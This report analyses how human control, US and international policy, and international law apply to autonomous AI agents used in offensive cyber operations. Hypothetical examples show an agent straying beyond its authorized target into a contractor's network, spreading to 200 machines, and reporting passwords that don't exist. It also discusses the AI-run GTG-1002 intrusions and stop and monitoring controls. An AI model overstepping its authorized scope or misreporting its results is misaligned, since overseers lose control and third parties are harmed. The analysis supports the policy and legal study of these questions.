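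An agent can revise its plan after every result and still meet the requirement that a system must not change its own mission parameters, provided that the plan is kept separate from the authorization. If a password fails and the agent tries an old software weakness instead, it has changed only its plan, but entering the contractor's network would change the mission. Türkiye's statement in the UN transcript draws a similar line for weapons, accepting autonomous functions within parameters that a human has already authorized. With a language model, though, the parameters are often just sentences, and the model may interpret "the shipbuilder's systems" to include the contractor's, which would change the mission even though the wording of the order stayed the same.

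Some cyber harm can also be undone, which is seldom true of an explosion. An agent might encrypt files and keep the key, or redirect a website's visitors and later restore the original address. An officer could reasonably scrutinise such an action less than permanently deleting the same files. She would still have to know that the key works, that somebody will keep it safe and that nobody will suffer in the meantime. If an agent took down the UK Department for Work and Pensions' online services, for example, restoring them wouldn't give a claimant back a missed appointment. When an agent copies data, the owner keeps the original but can never be sure that every copy is gone. Reversibility is therefore a reason to relax control over certain disruptions, but not over espionage.

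### A person who is responsible

Under the rolling text, responsibility cannot pass to machines, and states must ensure individual accountability through a responsible chain of command. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) argues that responsibility is meaningful only if people have meaningful control. Otherwise a government could appoint an officer to take the blame for actions she could neither foresee nor prevent.

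A service can name one person who answers for an operation on a computer network, but dividing the work among teams makes it easy to lose track of that person. One team may choose the target, a second run the agent and a third receive the access, as other teams apparently did after GTG-1002's break-ins. If the third team disrupts a system that the first approved only for spying, each can blame another. Recording who gave each approval, and passing that record on with the access, would meet much of the tracing condition. The named person would still need enough training to understand what the agent can do.

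Outsiders would benefit less. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) notes that even for physical weapons, public information doesn't always show how far a human was involved in an individual attack. Victims of an intrusion often don't know which country it came from, so a service can have excellent internal records and a fully accountable officer while the contractor never learns whom to complain to.

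### Does cyber need less control because it rarely kills?

There is a good case for treating cyber agents more leniently than weapons. Most intrusions injure nobody, and victims can sometimes restore what they lost from a backup. One of the strongest moral objections to autonomous weapons is that letting a machine decide who dies treats people as objects, and this hardly applies to a program that copies engine designs. Much of the ICRC's argument for new rules concerns weapons that target people, including soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender. If the worst outcomes are rare, strict control slows operations and requires more staff for little benefit.

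The reply is that death is only one way to measure harm. Unlike a missile, which damages what is near it, malicious software can reach everyone who uses the same program. In 2017, the destructive program NotPetya, which the US and British governments attributed to the Russian military, entered networks through Ukrainian accounting software and disrupted companies around the world. Disabling any one office computer would not have justified the safeguards of a missile launch, but disabling all the computers it hit might have. The harm can also become physical when the disabled machines belong to a hospital or a water company.

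Each argument is right about different decisions. Because intrusions rarely kill anyone, it is reasonable to let an agent open files or test passwords without asking, inside a network that a person has chosen. The rarity of deaths does little to justify letting the agent disrupt systems or spread, because a single mistake can then affect thousands of people and the worst outcome is hard to predict from the usual one.

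One proposal for autonomous cyber operations takes a similar approach and varies the control with the context. People would decide how much force to use, and when and how to respond to an attack. During the operation, they would keep closer control wherever civilian and military systems are mixed, as on most of the internet, and could allow more autonomy against an easily recognized target in an isolated network. They would also need training, as well as software they can understand, because operators tend to trust a computer over their own judgment.

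The context can change during an operation. The shipbuilder's design network may look isolated until the agent finds the connection to the contractor. The operation should then move to closer control, but only the agent has detected the connection. The proposal works better if the agent treats every newly discovered connection as a complex context until a person decides otherwise.

### Is the phrase too vague to guide anyone?

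Critics of "meaningful human control" can point to cases where it is unclear whether a person has it. Project Ploughshares asks whether control is meaningful if a person supervises a fleet of drones but cannot intervene in real time, or approves a target that an opaque system has chosen for reasons the person cannot understand. This ambiguity lets almost any government claim to comply, particularly if each government chooses its own form of control, as Russia wants.

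Older terms such as "human in the loop" don't specify which action they refer to. DiNapoli objects that they also set no minimum quality for the human's involvement and ignore what people do earlier, when they design and test a system. The term "meaningful human control" at least concerns how much control people have, but how much it requires depends entirely on what "meaningful" means.

Human Rights Watch sensibly replies that the content of the requirement matters more than its name. Nobody could follow the phrase by itself, but an officer can follow an instruction to limit the duration, list the permitted targets and make sure someone can switch the system off. Other legal standards began just as vaguely. A driver learns little from the phrase "reasonable care", but courts have given it content by deciding what was careless in one accident after another.

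That reply is weaker for intrusions than for weapons. Courts and the public seldom learn what an intelligence service authorized an agent to do, so court cases would rarely clarify a vague standard. Governments that want a standard for cyber agents would have to write most of the detail in advance, and the December draft leaves them to work out what counts as a perimeter or an engagement in a computer network.

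## Do existing rules on military AI cover cyber agents?

Several existing rules cover cyber agents, but in general terms that don't specify which decisions in an intrusion a person must make. The US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons has the most detailed rules, but it excludes cyber operations. The international documents are broad enough to cover cyber operations, but they aren't legally binding and mostly concern how armed forces develop, test and supervise their AI.

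### The US directive on autonomous weapons

Directive 3000.09 is the Pentagon's policy on weapons that can select and attack targets without further human intervention. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued it in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) replaced his version in January 2023 and is the current text. The directive applies to the whole department but not to civilian intelligence services such as the CIA.

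The directive excludes "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities". It does cover non-lethal and "non-kinetic" force, which works without a physical blow, as a radio jammer does, in addition to bombs and bullets. Without the exclusion, malicious software that disables a radar might count as non-kinetic force.

The directive has excluded cyber systems since it was first issued in 2012. Nextgov's *Pentagon exempts cyber weapons from collateral damage directive* quotes the original wording, which excluded "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace systems for cyberspace operations". The 2023 exclusion may be slightly wider because it no longer depends on what a system is for. The 2012 definition of an autonomous weapon, reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, also referred to intervention "by a human operator". The 2023 definition drops the word "human", but this changes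 little because the new glossary defines an operator as a person.

The exclusion frees cyber agents from some demanding requirements. Commanders and operators of an autonomous weapon must be able to exercise appropriate judgment over its use of force. The weapon must complete its attack within the time and area they intended, and if it can't, it must stop or ask the operator for input. Operators need clear procedures for switching it on and off. Unless an exception applies, three senior officials must approve the weapon before formal development and again before its first operational use. Among other things, they must check that the design accounts for risks to non-targets. A substantial change in the intended targets or surroundings requires a new approval, although the deputy secretary can waive the review for urgent military need.

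Suppose these rules applied to an agent ordered to disable the shipbuilder's design system. If the agent discovered that the system runs on the contractor's network, it couldn't complete its task within the area the officer intended, so it would have to stop or ask her.

The directive's requirements also depend on how precisely a person chooses the targets. A weapon counts as semi-autonomous, and is exempt from the senior review, if an operator has selected the individual targets or a "specific target group", such as a particular flotilla. A general class of targets, such as a model of tank, does not qualify. The chair of the weapons talks drew much the same line between a group of named targets and a category.

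### Why the Pentagon left cyber out

When the Pentagon updated the directive, it saw no need to add a cyber requirement "at this time" because "a number of different policies" already governed cyber systems. Michael Horowitz, who directed the Pentagon's emerging capabilities policy office, gave this official explanation, quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems*.

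This is a fair point, because the exclusion only means that one directive doesn't apply, and American cyber operators still need authorization under other rules. But Horowitz didn't name the other policies, and much of US policy on offensive cyber operations is classified, so outsiders can't check whether it requires a person to choose each target or approve each spread to a new network. He also gave his reason more than two years before the campaign Anthropic disclosed, so he probably didn't have agents like those it used in mind.

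According to Nextgov, the 2012 exemption gave military programmers more freedom to automate, which would let commanders launch cyber operations faster and help make up for a shortage of specialists. For Plan X, a program to build a command system for offensive cyber tools, the Pentagon was already asking contractors how planners could mark actions for execution "without operator monitoring". It also wanted missions that could continue after losing communications. Nextgov warned that more automation could let mistakes go unchecked.

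### The revision ordered in 2026

President Trump ordered an update of the directive on June 5, 2026, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). He gave the Pentagon until September 3 and required a review every year after that. The revision was still under way in late September, according to a *Washington Post* account relayed by the Romanian newspaper Adevărul in *SUA și Rusia au slăbit regulile privind controlul armelor autonome*. No new version appears to have been published by early December, so the 2023 text probably still applies.

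The memorandum contains no instruction to keep or remove the cyber exclusion. Other signs point to a looser directive. A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask what would protect service members and allies if a rapid update sped up the introduction of weapons, shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgment. Adevărul also reports that US and Russian negotiators at the September weapons talks in Geneva had removed a provision requiring a person to verify targets identified by AI. The newspaper suggests this could indicate how Washington will regulate its own forces.

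The Pentagon revised its doctrine on choosing targets in April without public disclosure. The revision foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. That would move people from in the loop to on the loop. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select targets autonomously. Both statements can be true if the doctrine describes future systems and the official described present ones.

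Some outside experts want the directive to cover more software. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software that combines sensor data, picks targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. The directive would then cover a program that directs a drone strike, but it would not cover an agent that breaks into networks unless the Pentagon also removed its exclusion for cyber capabilities.

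Removing the directive's exclusion for cyber capabilities could still leave many cyber agents without senior review. The directive applies only to weapons, so it probably wouldn't cover an agent built only to copy files. An agent that disables servers might count as a weapon, but the directive exempts some autonomous weapons from senior review if they use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment. Many disruptive cyber operations could arguably qualify for that exemption. A revision meant to cover cyber agents would therefore have to specify which disruptions are serious enough to require senior review, such as those affecting a hospital or a power supply.

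Congress may add its own requirements. A House version of the annual defense bill would instruct the Pentagon to update the directive, while a Senate version has more specific rules on military AI, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. But the public might learn little about how a stricter directive worked in practice. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) notes that the Pentagon has disclosed little about how it applies the current one.

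### Rules that do apply to American cyber agents

In 2020 the Pentagon adopted ethical principles for all its AI, with no exception for cyber. Personnel must exercise appropriate judgment and care and remain responsible for the AI they use. Each AI capability must have explicit, well-defined uses. The department must also be able to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and to "disengage or deactivate" a system that behaves in unintended ways. An officer running a cyber agent must follow these principles even though the weapons directive doesn't apply to her.

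It is doubtful whether the department follows such principles closely. In 2021, it restated its approach in a memo with six tenets, including oversight, verification and real-time monitoring. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials on ten military AI projects. Four said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the tenets, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system once in use, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told KJZZ that the tenets are in "a memo" rather than "a department instruction".

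The ten projects are a small sample of more than 300, and some were at an early stage. Most had taken at least first steps to follow the tenets. Cyber units may do better or worse. But according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026), the office meant to help them had filled only three of its ten authorized positions by February 2026, and the department had not completed 29 of the 64 efforts in its responsible AI plan by April. The council that coordinates this work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025.

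Unlike the Pentagon's principles, NSPM-11 also applies to the intelligence agencies. It requires all the AI they adopt to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". It defines a system as controllable if people can monitor its operation and results and "take corrective action as needed". A cyber agent would probably meet this definition if an officer watches its log and has a working stop button. It might also meet it if the officer only reads the agent's report afterwards and then repairs the damage, because the definition doesn't specify when the correction must happen.

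The memorandum binds US agencies, but it gives outsiders no rights they could enforce in court, so the contractor in the example couldn't rely on it. It also ordered a classified annex and a policy on the use of AI in national security systems, either of which could contain stricter rules for cyber agents.

### The Political Declaration

The United States also promoted its approach abroad through the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, which it presented in February 2023 at the first REAIM summit. By November 1 of that year, 32 states had endorsed it. Shawn Steene, a Pentagon adviser who helped develop the declaration, and Chris Jenks, a legal adviser to the US Army who did not, published a clause-by-clause commentary on it, *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (Steene and Jenks,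 2023).

The Declaration covers cyber operations by armed forces, including both espionage and effects operations. Its description of AI includes applications that "perform tasks that remain purely in the digital realm". The Declaration doesn't define "military AI capabilities", but Steene and Jenks explain that the term covers everything from weapons to payroll software, including systems that collect intelligence.

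The Declaration applies only to military use of AI. A government can endorse it and follow it faithfully in its armed forces, yet assign its network intrusions to a civilian intelligence service or a private group, and the Declaration would not cover those intrusions. This is a large gap because civilian services carry out much espionage.

The November version dropped a clause from the February version that called on states to keep humans in control of decisions about using nuclear weapons. That was the only clause that reserved a particular decision for people. The ten remaining clauses (A to J) cover how armed forces build AI systems and prepare people to use them. For example, they say armed forces should adopt the principles (A), review whether their systems comply with the law (B), reduce unintended bias (D) and use appropriate care (E).

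Other clauses have more practical consequences for an intrusion:

- **Senior oversight (C).** Senior officials should oversee the development and deployment of AI with "high-consequence applications". Steene and Jenks point out that this clause omits use. An official could approve the agent before it enters service and never hear about the shipbuilder or the contractor.
- **Records (F).** A military's own personnel should be able to understand and audit how it developed a system. They gain no right to see inside a model bought from a company unless the contract provides one, and outsiders gain no access at all.
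- **Training (G).** People who use or approve AI should understand it well enough to resist automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's recommendation without thinking. This would help an officer who receives an agent's report of passwords that don't exist.
- **Defined uses (H).** Every system should have explicit, well-defined uses. A general programming agent fits this badly, unless the military defines the permitted uses for its own configuration.
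- **Testing (I).** Armed forces should test a system within those uses throughout its life. If the supplier updates the model, the earlier test results may no longer hold.
- **Stopping (J).** There should be safeguards against failure, "for example" the ability to disengage or deactivate a system. The words "for example" leave a military free to choose other safeguards.

In the commentary on clause J, Steene and Jenks mention rockets with automatic self-destruct systems, which react faster than a person could. A cyber agent could likewise shut itself down when it detects that it has left the permitted network, before the officer has seen the log. The Declaration would allow this safeguard even though no human takes part in the shutdown.

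The preamble comes closest to requiring human control during an operation. It calls for military use of AI to be accountable, including through use "within a responsible human chain of command and control". In the shipbuilder operation, somebody in that chain would have to answer for what the agent does, but would not have to approve the move into the contractor's network.

The Declaration creates no legal obligations. Endorsing states promise to follow its measures and to release "appropriate information" about how they do so, and each state decides what is appropriate. Steene and Jenks called it a first step and expected the endorsers to meet regularly from early 2024. It can still matter, because a government that has publicly promised to test its agents is easier to criticize if it fails to do so.

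The Declaration's standing under the present US administration is uncertain, because NSPM-11, which replaced an earlier memorandum on AI and national security, neither confirms nor withdraws it. Its clauses on bias, defined uses and deactivation closely follow the Pentagon's own ethical principles, so that content remains in place within the department. The United States has shown less interest in promoting such commitments abroad, as was clear at the latest REAIM summit.

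### The REAIM summits

The Netherlands and South Korea started the REAIM summits so that governments could agree on general principles for military AI. More than 50 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the "Call to Action" in The Hague in 2023. More than 60, including the United States but not China, endorsed the "Blueprint for Action" in Seoul in 2024. These figures come from *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), published by RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore.

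The summits cover military AI in general, including agents used by an army's cyber command, but their principles have little to do with networks in particular. Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, which hosted the 2026 summit, summarizes the principles from the first two summits as compliance with international law, human responsibility, and appropriate human judgment and control, "especially regarding the use of force". The Seoul document also refers to meaningful human control. The emphasis on force makes the principles more relevant to an agent that shuts down a power station than to one that reads email.

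At the third summit, in A Coruña in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries attending signed a document called "Pathways to Action". Its 20 principles include human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command, risk assessment, testing and training, according to *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (Reuters, in Dawn, 2026). Under the document, countries should also share information about their national oversight "where consistent with national security", an exception that could cover most information about cyber operations.

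More governments joined later. RSIS counted 40 endorsements on February 26, and *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), a list from the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Spain, the host country, had 45 by July. The list includes Britain, France, the Netherlands and Ukraine but not the United States, China, Russia, Israel, Iran or North Korea, so several of the states with the most experience in offensive cyber operations have not endorsed the declaration.

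Neither Washington nor Beijing gave a reason in the report carried by Dawn. Delegates said tension between the United States and its European allies had made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements. Yasmin Afina, a researcher at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, said some were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies. The Dutch defense minister, Ruben Brekelmans, compared the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which governments want responsible limits but fear restricting themselves while their adversaries don't. That fear is probably stronger in cyberspace, because a government can see an adversary's tanks by satellite but has no comparable way to see whether the adversary's cyber agents ask for permission.

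RSIS is concerned by the falling number of endorsements but doesn't think REAIM has become irrelevant, because middle powers founded it and can keep leading it. The A Coruña document adopted a recommendation that national policies should guarantee human responsibility throughout an AI system's life. It left out a permanent forum for dialogue and a network of experts, both of which could have worked out what such responsibility means for a cyber agent. No country had committed to hosting a fourth summit when RSIS published its analysis.

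### The UN General Assembly

The Netherlands and South Korea also took the subject to the UN General Assembly, which adopted non-binding resolutions on military AI in 2024 (79/239) and 2025 (80/58). According to RSIS, the resolutions were meant to bring some of REAIM's ideas to governments that had not taken part in the summits, so like REAIM they cover military AI broadly and lack detail about network operations.

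In the second resolution, the Assembly asked for three days of informal exchanges in Geneva, which the UN scheduled for June 2026. These exchanges could be useful for addressing cyber agents because, unlike the weapons talks, they don't depend on software counting as a weapon. But they have no mandate to produce a binding rule, so governments would have to choose to take any agreement further.

### Can a supplier's terms limit an operation?

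A company that supplies an AI model can sometimes stop an operation that no government rule prevents. Anthropic did so in 2025 when it banned the accounts behind the GTG-1002 campaign. In February 2026, a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over the conditions on military use of Anthropic's models raised the practical question of whether a supplier could also stop an operation by its own government.

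Anthropic's two main conditions in the public dispute concerned mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and hacking played little part. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* notes that the definitions in Directive 3000.09 had become part of the debate. A contract that bans "autonomous weapons" as the directive defines them would not clearly stop a cyber agent, because the directive leaves out cyber capabilities, and it would hardly restrict espionage. A supplier that wants to limit offensive cyber operations has to write that limit into its terms separately.

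The US government is trying to make such limits harder to enforce. NSPM-11 requires agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system that the armed forces depend on. Agencies must also seek to end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the memorandum's policies, though they can grant waivers of up to a year. The title of Freedberg's (2026) analysis, *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*, links the memorandum to the dispute.

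There is a serious argument for this policy. A commander can't rely on a system that a company might switch off halfway through an operation, and citizens don't elect the company's managers. Suppliers would also be poor supervisors of secret operations, because they may not see what their model does on a classified network. But a supplier is one of the few parties outside the chain of command that could refuse to take part in an unlawful attack. It is also unclear whether the government would treat a model's learned refusal, such as declining to attack a hospital's network, as a useful safeguard or as a supplier preventing use.

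### The rules compared

| Instrument | Does it cover cyber agents? | What it requires of people | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 (2023) | No, it excludes them | Appropriate human judgment over the use of force; senior review of some autonomous weapons | Binds the Defense Department, with waivers |
| Pentagon AI principles (2020) and tenets (2021) | Yes, as part of the department's AI | Judgment and care; ability to deactivate a system | Internal policy, unevenly followed |
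| NSPM-11 (2026) | Yes, including those of intelligence agencies | Ability to monitor a system and correct it | Binds US agencies; outsiders can't enforce it |
| Political Declaration (2023) | Yes, if the armed forces use them | Responsible chain of command, senior oversight, training and safeguards | Not binding |
| REAIM documents (2023, 2024, 2026) | Yes, as part of military AI in general | Human responsibility and appropriate judgment, especially over force | Not binding |
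| UN resolutions 79/239 and 80/58 | Yes, as part of military AI in general | General principles and further discussion | Not binding |
| Suppliers' terms of use | Only if the terms mention such use | Depends on the contract | Contractual; US policy limits enforcement |

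## What does international law require of whoever launches an autonomous cyber operation?

International law holds a state responsible for what its cyber agents do, just as if its personnel had typed every command. During an armed conflict, the law requires people to check the target, weigh the expected harm to civilians and take precautions against it. In peacetime, when most cyber operations take place, the law mainly prohibits certain effects on other countries and barely restricts espionage.

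Much of the legal debate starts from *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), in which an international group of experts set out how existing law applies to cyber operations. The manual isn't binding, and the experts disagreed on several questions that matter for agents.

### When is a cyber operation an attack?

The strictest wartime rules for protecting civilians apply only to "attacks". Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary", and lawyers disagree on when software is violent. Rain Liivoja, a law professor at the University of Queensland, describes the range of views in the Lieber Institute's *CyCon 2026 Series* (2026). Suppose the shipbuilder's country is at war and an enemy agent is inside the company's network:

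- The agent makes a crane drop its load. All the Tallinn experts would call this an attack, because they could reasonably expect it to injure people or damage objects.
- The agent ruins the design computers so badly that the company has to replace parts. Most of the experts treated this as a form of damage, and therefore as an attack.
- The agent disables the computers, but the company can repair them by reinstalling software. Only a minority of the experts would call this an attack.
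- The agent deletes the designs and the computers keep working. Some lawyers consider this an attack because data can itself be an object, and several states have recently adopted that view.

Merely copying the designs isn't an attack under any of these views. Liivoja says Ukraine has recently endorsed the first two positions. He considers treaty reform unrealistic for now, so he expects the law to develop through military guidance, national legislation and the positions that governments publish.

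The dispute matters more for an agent than for a program with a fixed function. An officer who orders an agent to "stop the shipbuilder's design work" may not know whether it will delete files, lock accounts or wreck the computers, so she may not know whether she is ordering an attack. The safe course is to treat the operation as an attack if any action the agent could take would count as one.

Operations that fall short of an attack still come under the laws of war. Armed forces must take "constant care" to spare civilians in all their military operations, and the Tallinn experts thought this required them to stay aware of the situation throughout the operation. An officer who gives the order and doesn't check the results for several days would struggle to show such care.

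### Can a commander comply before the agent has chosen its path?

The rule of distinction allows attacks only on combatants and military objectives. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the anticipated military advantage. Attackers must also take precautions: they have to do everything feasible to verify the target, choose methods that reduce civilian harm, and call off the attack if the target turns out to be civilian or the expected harm would be excessive.

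Article 57 of the Protocol places the duty of precaution on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". Eric Talbot Jensen, a law professor who has advised US commanders, argues in Liivoja and Väljataga's *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities under International Law* (2021) that this wording covers everyone from the planners to the senior commanders, so they remain responsible when a machine carries out the attack. He borrows Merel Ekelhof's example of a fighter pilot who can't see the target through bad weather and relies on the aircraft's systems and on the staff, including a lawyer, who checked the target beforehand. If this is lawful, using an agent to carry out a decision that people have properly made can be lawful too.

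But the comparison works only if people have made that decision. The pilot's colleagues had checked a particular target before takeoff, whereas an agent looking for the design server may attack machines that nobody has checked.

Planners can settle a lot in advance. Stuxnet's developers, for example, limited where the worm would do damage and gave it an end date of June 24, 2012. An officer could plan a wartime attack in a similar way if the target is easy to identify from technical data, has no connection to civilian systems and is unlikely to change before the agent arrives. She would also need an agent that behaves predictably and stops when in doubt. Few networks meet these conditions, and the shipbuilder's would not because it is connected to the maintenance contractor.

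Proportionality is harder to settle beforehand. An agent may be able to count a server's users, but whether the harm to them is excessive depends on the military advantage expected from the attack, which can change within days as the war does. Masahiro Kurosaki, whom Jensen cites, argues that the law does not require human commanders to make this judgment if a machine can make it adequately. Jensen leaves open whether machines will ever be able to.

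Meeting the duty to call off an attack also depends on a person or a system noticing that circumstances have changed. If nobody is watching, the agent itself has to recognize, for example, that it has reached a hospital's server.

A commander can therefore comply with the law before launch only for the paths she understands well enough to assess. She can make more paths acceptable by restricting the agent to systems whose loss she has already weighed, and by making it stop and ask about anything else. This reading of the law has had little testing in practice. When Jensen wrote his chapter, no one was publicly known to have used a fully autonomous cyber tool in an armed conflict.

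### Civilians who launch agents

Civilians launch cyber operations in wartime too. The IT Army of Ukraine, a volunteer hacking group, gained about 300,000 Telegram subscribers within weeks of Russia's 2022 invasion. The laws of war protect civilians from attack except while they take a direct part in hostilities. Under the ICRC's 2009 guidance, a civilian's act counts as direct participation only if, among other things, it causes harm in "one causal step" or is an integral part of a specific, coordinated operation that does.

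Saito, Godsoe and Phan (2026) argue in *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* that this test works poorly for autonomous agents. A hacker who approves each step of an agent's attack takes a direct part in hostilities, but one who only sets a goal and leaves may not, because the agent makes the decisions that cause the harm. The test would then treat him much like a weapons designer. They propose looking at how much the person had decided at launch.

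One objection is that laying a mine or launching a delayed computer attack already counts as direct participation in hostilities under the ICRC's guidance. Saito and colleagues distinguish these cases because whoever lays a mine has already decided what will set it off. If they are right, the present test perversely makes a civilian who supervises an agent closely a lawful target, while one who lets it run keeps his protection from attack, although he could still be prosecuted for hacking.

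### Reviewing a weapon that keeps changing

Article 36 of the Protocol requires a state to determine whether international law would prohibit using a new weapon in some or all circumstances. The United States has not ratified the Protocol but reviews its weapons under its own policy. These reviews are becoming relevant to cyber agents in practice. Australia, for example, is investing in autonomous cyber capabilities that use AI, according to the Australian Army Research Centre's *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and International Law on the Use of Force*.

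Alec Tattersall and Damian Copeland, two specialists in weapons review, argue in Liivoja and Väljataga's volume that reviewers don't need to know exactly how an agent will do its damage, as long as its effects are predictable or someone can limit them. If a state can't properly analyze an expected use of the agent, it will probably have to restrict or forbid that use.

States also have to decide which parts of an agent to review. Tattersall and Copeland would normally leave out the part that gains access to a network but include the part that identifies the target once inside. They also describe a broader review, modeled on safety rules for aircraft and car software, that would cover anything that could cause serious harm, including how the agent spreads and what code it leaves behind. The broader review seems better suited to an agent based on a language model, because the same model may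 handle all of these functions.

A substantial change to a weapon requires a new review, and an agent's behavior or effects can change in several ways. Suppose reviewers approve an agent for disabling the software of a military radar. If engineers later give it a tool for wiping disks, it clearly needs a new review. If the supplier updates the model, the agent may use the same tools and instructions differently. If the enemy connects the radar to a civilian air traffic system, the same agent will have different effects.

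Tattersall and Copeland recognize that adaptive software could change its methods constantly. It is also unsettled whether a review must cover later versions, software and training data, as Yang (2025) notes for autonomous weapons in *Applying International Law to AI in the Military Domain*.

No reviewer could repeat the review after every step the agent takes. A workable alternative would be to approve a specific combination of model, tools and target types, and to require a new review whenever one of these changes. An agent that writes its own tools during an operation could defeat this arrangement unless a control outside the agent limits what those tools can reach.

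The duty to review also depends on how a state expects to use the agent. An agent meant only for copying files is not normally a weapon, so a state could skip the review even if one more command would make it destructive.

### What the law prohibits in peacetime

Outside armed conflict, the main rules protect states from one another. Michael Schmitt, who directed the Tallinn project, writes in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and the International Law of Sovereignty and Intervention* (2020) that cyber operations are more likely to break the rule of respect for sovereignty than any other. He explains that a state can violate another's sovereignty by causing certain effects on its territory. Physical damage clearly counts, and so, on the prevailing view, does a permanent loss of function. A state can also violate sovereignty without causing damage, by interfering with something only a government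 may do, such as collecting taxes or running elections.

Governments disagree about this rule. In 2018 the UK's attorney general said that international law contains no specific ban on violating sovereignty in cyberspace. France, however, regards any digital effects that another state produces on French territory as a violation. When Schmitt wrote, no other state had publicly adopted the British view, although the Pentagon's general counsel had shown some sympathy for it.

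Governments broadly accept the ban on intervention, but it is narrow. It prohibits one state from coercing another over matters the other is free to decide, such as its elections or foreign policy. Using an agent to alter another state's vote counts would break this rule, but using one to spread false stories about a candidate might not, because voters can still choose.

An agent's unintended effects can violate sovereignty but can't amount to intervention, which requires intent. If an agent sent to map a network unexpectedly causes serious damage, the state that sent it has violated sovereignty. Suppose instead that an agent steals vaccine research during a pandemic and the laboratory shuts down to check its data. The delay could cost lives, but on Schmitt's reasoning it isn't intervention if the state behind the theft didn't mean to impede the other country's response.

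Schmitt also argues that an honest mistake should not excuse a violation of sovereignty, although the law on this is unsettled. He reasons that the less control a state has over an operation, the fairer it is for that state to bear the consequences of an error. This gives governments a reason to supervise their agents even where no rule requires it. International law excuses some operations that would otherwise be unlawful, for example when they qualify as countermeasures or the state can plead necessity.

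A state may also have duties concerning agents it didn't launch. Under the principle of due diligence, it must not knowingly let others use its territory to violate another state's rights. Yang lists this among the basic obligations that apply to military AI, but governments disagree on whether it is binding in cyberspace. The principle requires reasonable efforts but not success. If an agent attacks the shipbuilder from a rented server in a third country, that country would have to act once it knew about the attack and could do something about it, but a fast operation might be over by then.

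### Why espionage leaves the largest gap

According to Schmitt, lawyers generally don't consider cyber espionage in itself a violation of international law. *Tallinn Manual 2.0* takes the same view of peacetime espionage, though the methods a spy uses may break another rule. Some scholars disagree, including Russell Buchan, who has written a book on the subject.

Suppose the officer's agent copies the engine designs, then enters the maintenance contractor's network without asking for approval and installs itself on 200 machines, but damages nothing. Although the agent has chosen a new target and spread, on the usual view this breaks no international rule. The intrusion might violate sovereignty as France interprets it. The law becomes clearer only if the agent escalates to disruption.

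The people behind such an intrusion may still be committing crimes under the victims' national laws, as GTG-1002's operators probably did, but that doesn't make the operation a violation of international law. Governments have little incentive to agree on an international ban because many of them spy too. Schmitt suspects that states are similarly reluctant to accept a strict rule on sovereignty because it could prohibit their own operations. Agents make this gap in the law more serious because a state can use them to break into thousands of companies with little effort, and international law sets no clear limit on the number.

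### Who answers for an agent that exceeds its instructions?

A state violates international law when an act attributable to it breaches one of its obligations. Lawyers usually decide attribution using the Articles on State Responsibility, which the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001. In Liivoja and Väljataga's volume, Samuli Haataja applies these articles to cyber agents. He treats the agent as a tool, which cannot exceed its authority in the legal sense, so attribution depends on whether the people who launched it were acting for the state.

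The conduct of soldiers, intelligence officers and other state organs is attributable to the state even if they disobey orders, as long as they act in an official capacity. In the *Caire* case of 1929, Mexican officers killed a French boarding-house owner after failing to extort money from him. Their acts were attributable to Mexico because the officers had worn uniforms and used their barracks.

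The rules for private actors depend on their relationship with the state:

| Who launches the agent | Is an unexpected act by the agent attributable to the state? | What if the people exceed their instructions? |
|---|---|---|
| Armed forces or another state organ | Yes | Still attributable, unless they acted purely privately |
| Company with legal power to exercise government authority | Yes, if it was using that authority | Still attributable, unless it acted purely privately |
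| Firm or hackers acting on a state's instructions | Yes, if the act was incidental to the mission | Attributable only if incidental to the mission |
| Group under a state's effective control | Yes, within the operation the state controlled | Attributable only if an essential part of that operation |
| Independent hackers | No, unless the state adopts the act as its own | Not applicable |

The Tallinn experts illustrate the rule for instructions with a company that a state authorizes to attack another country's industrial systems. If the malware spreads to a third country, any damage it causes there is attributable to the state. If the company decides on its own to use malware made for one country against another, that attack is not attributable to the state. By the same reasoning, a state that sent a private firm after the shipbuilder would probably have to answer for an agent that strayed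 into the maintenance contractor's network in search of the designs. It would not have to answer for a theft from one of the firm's business rivals.

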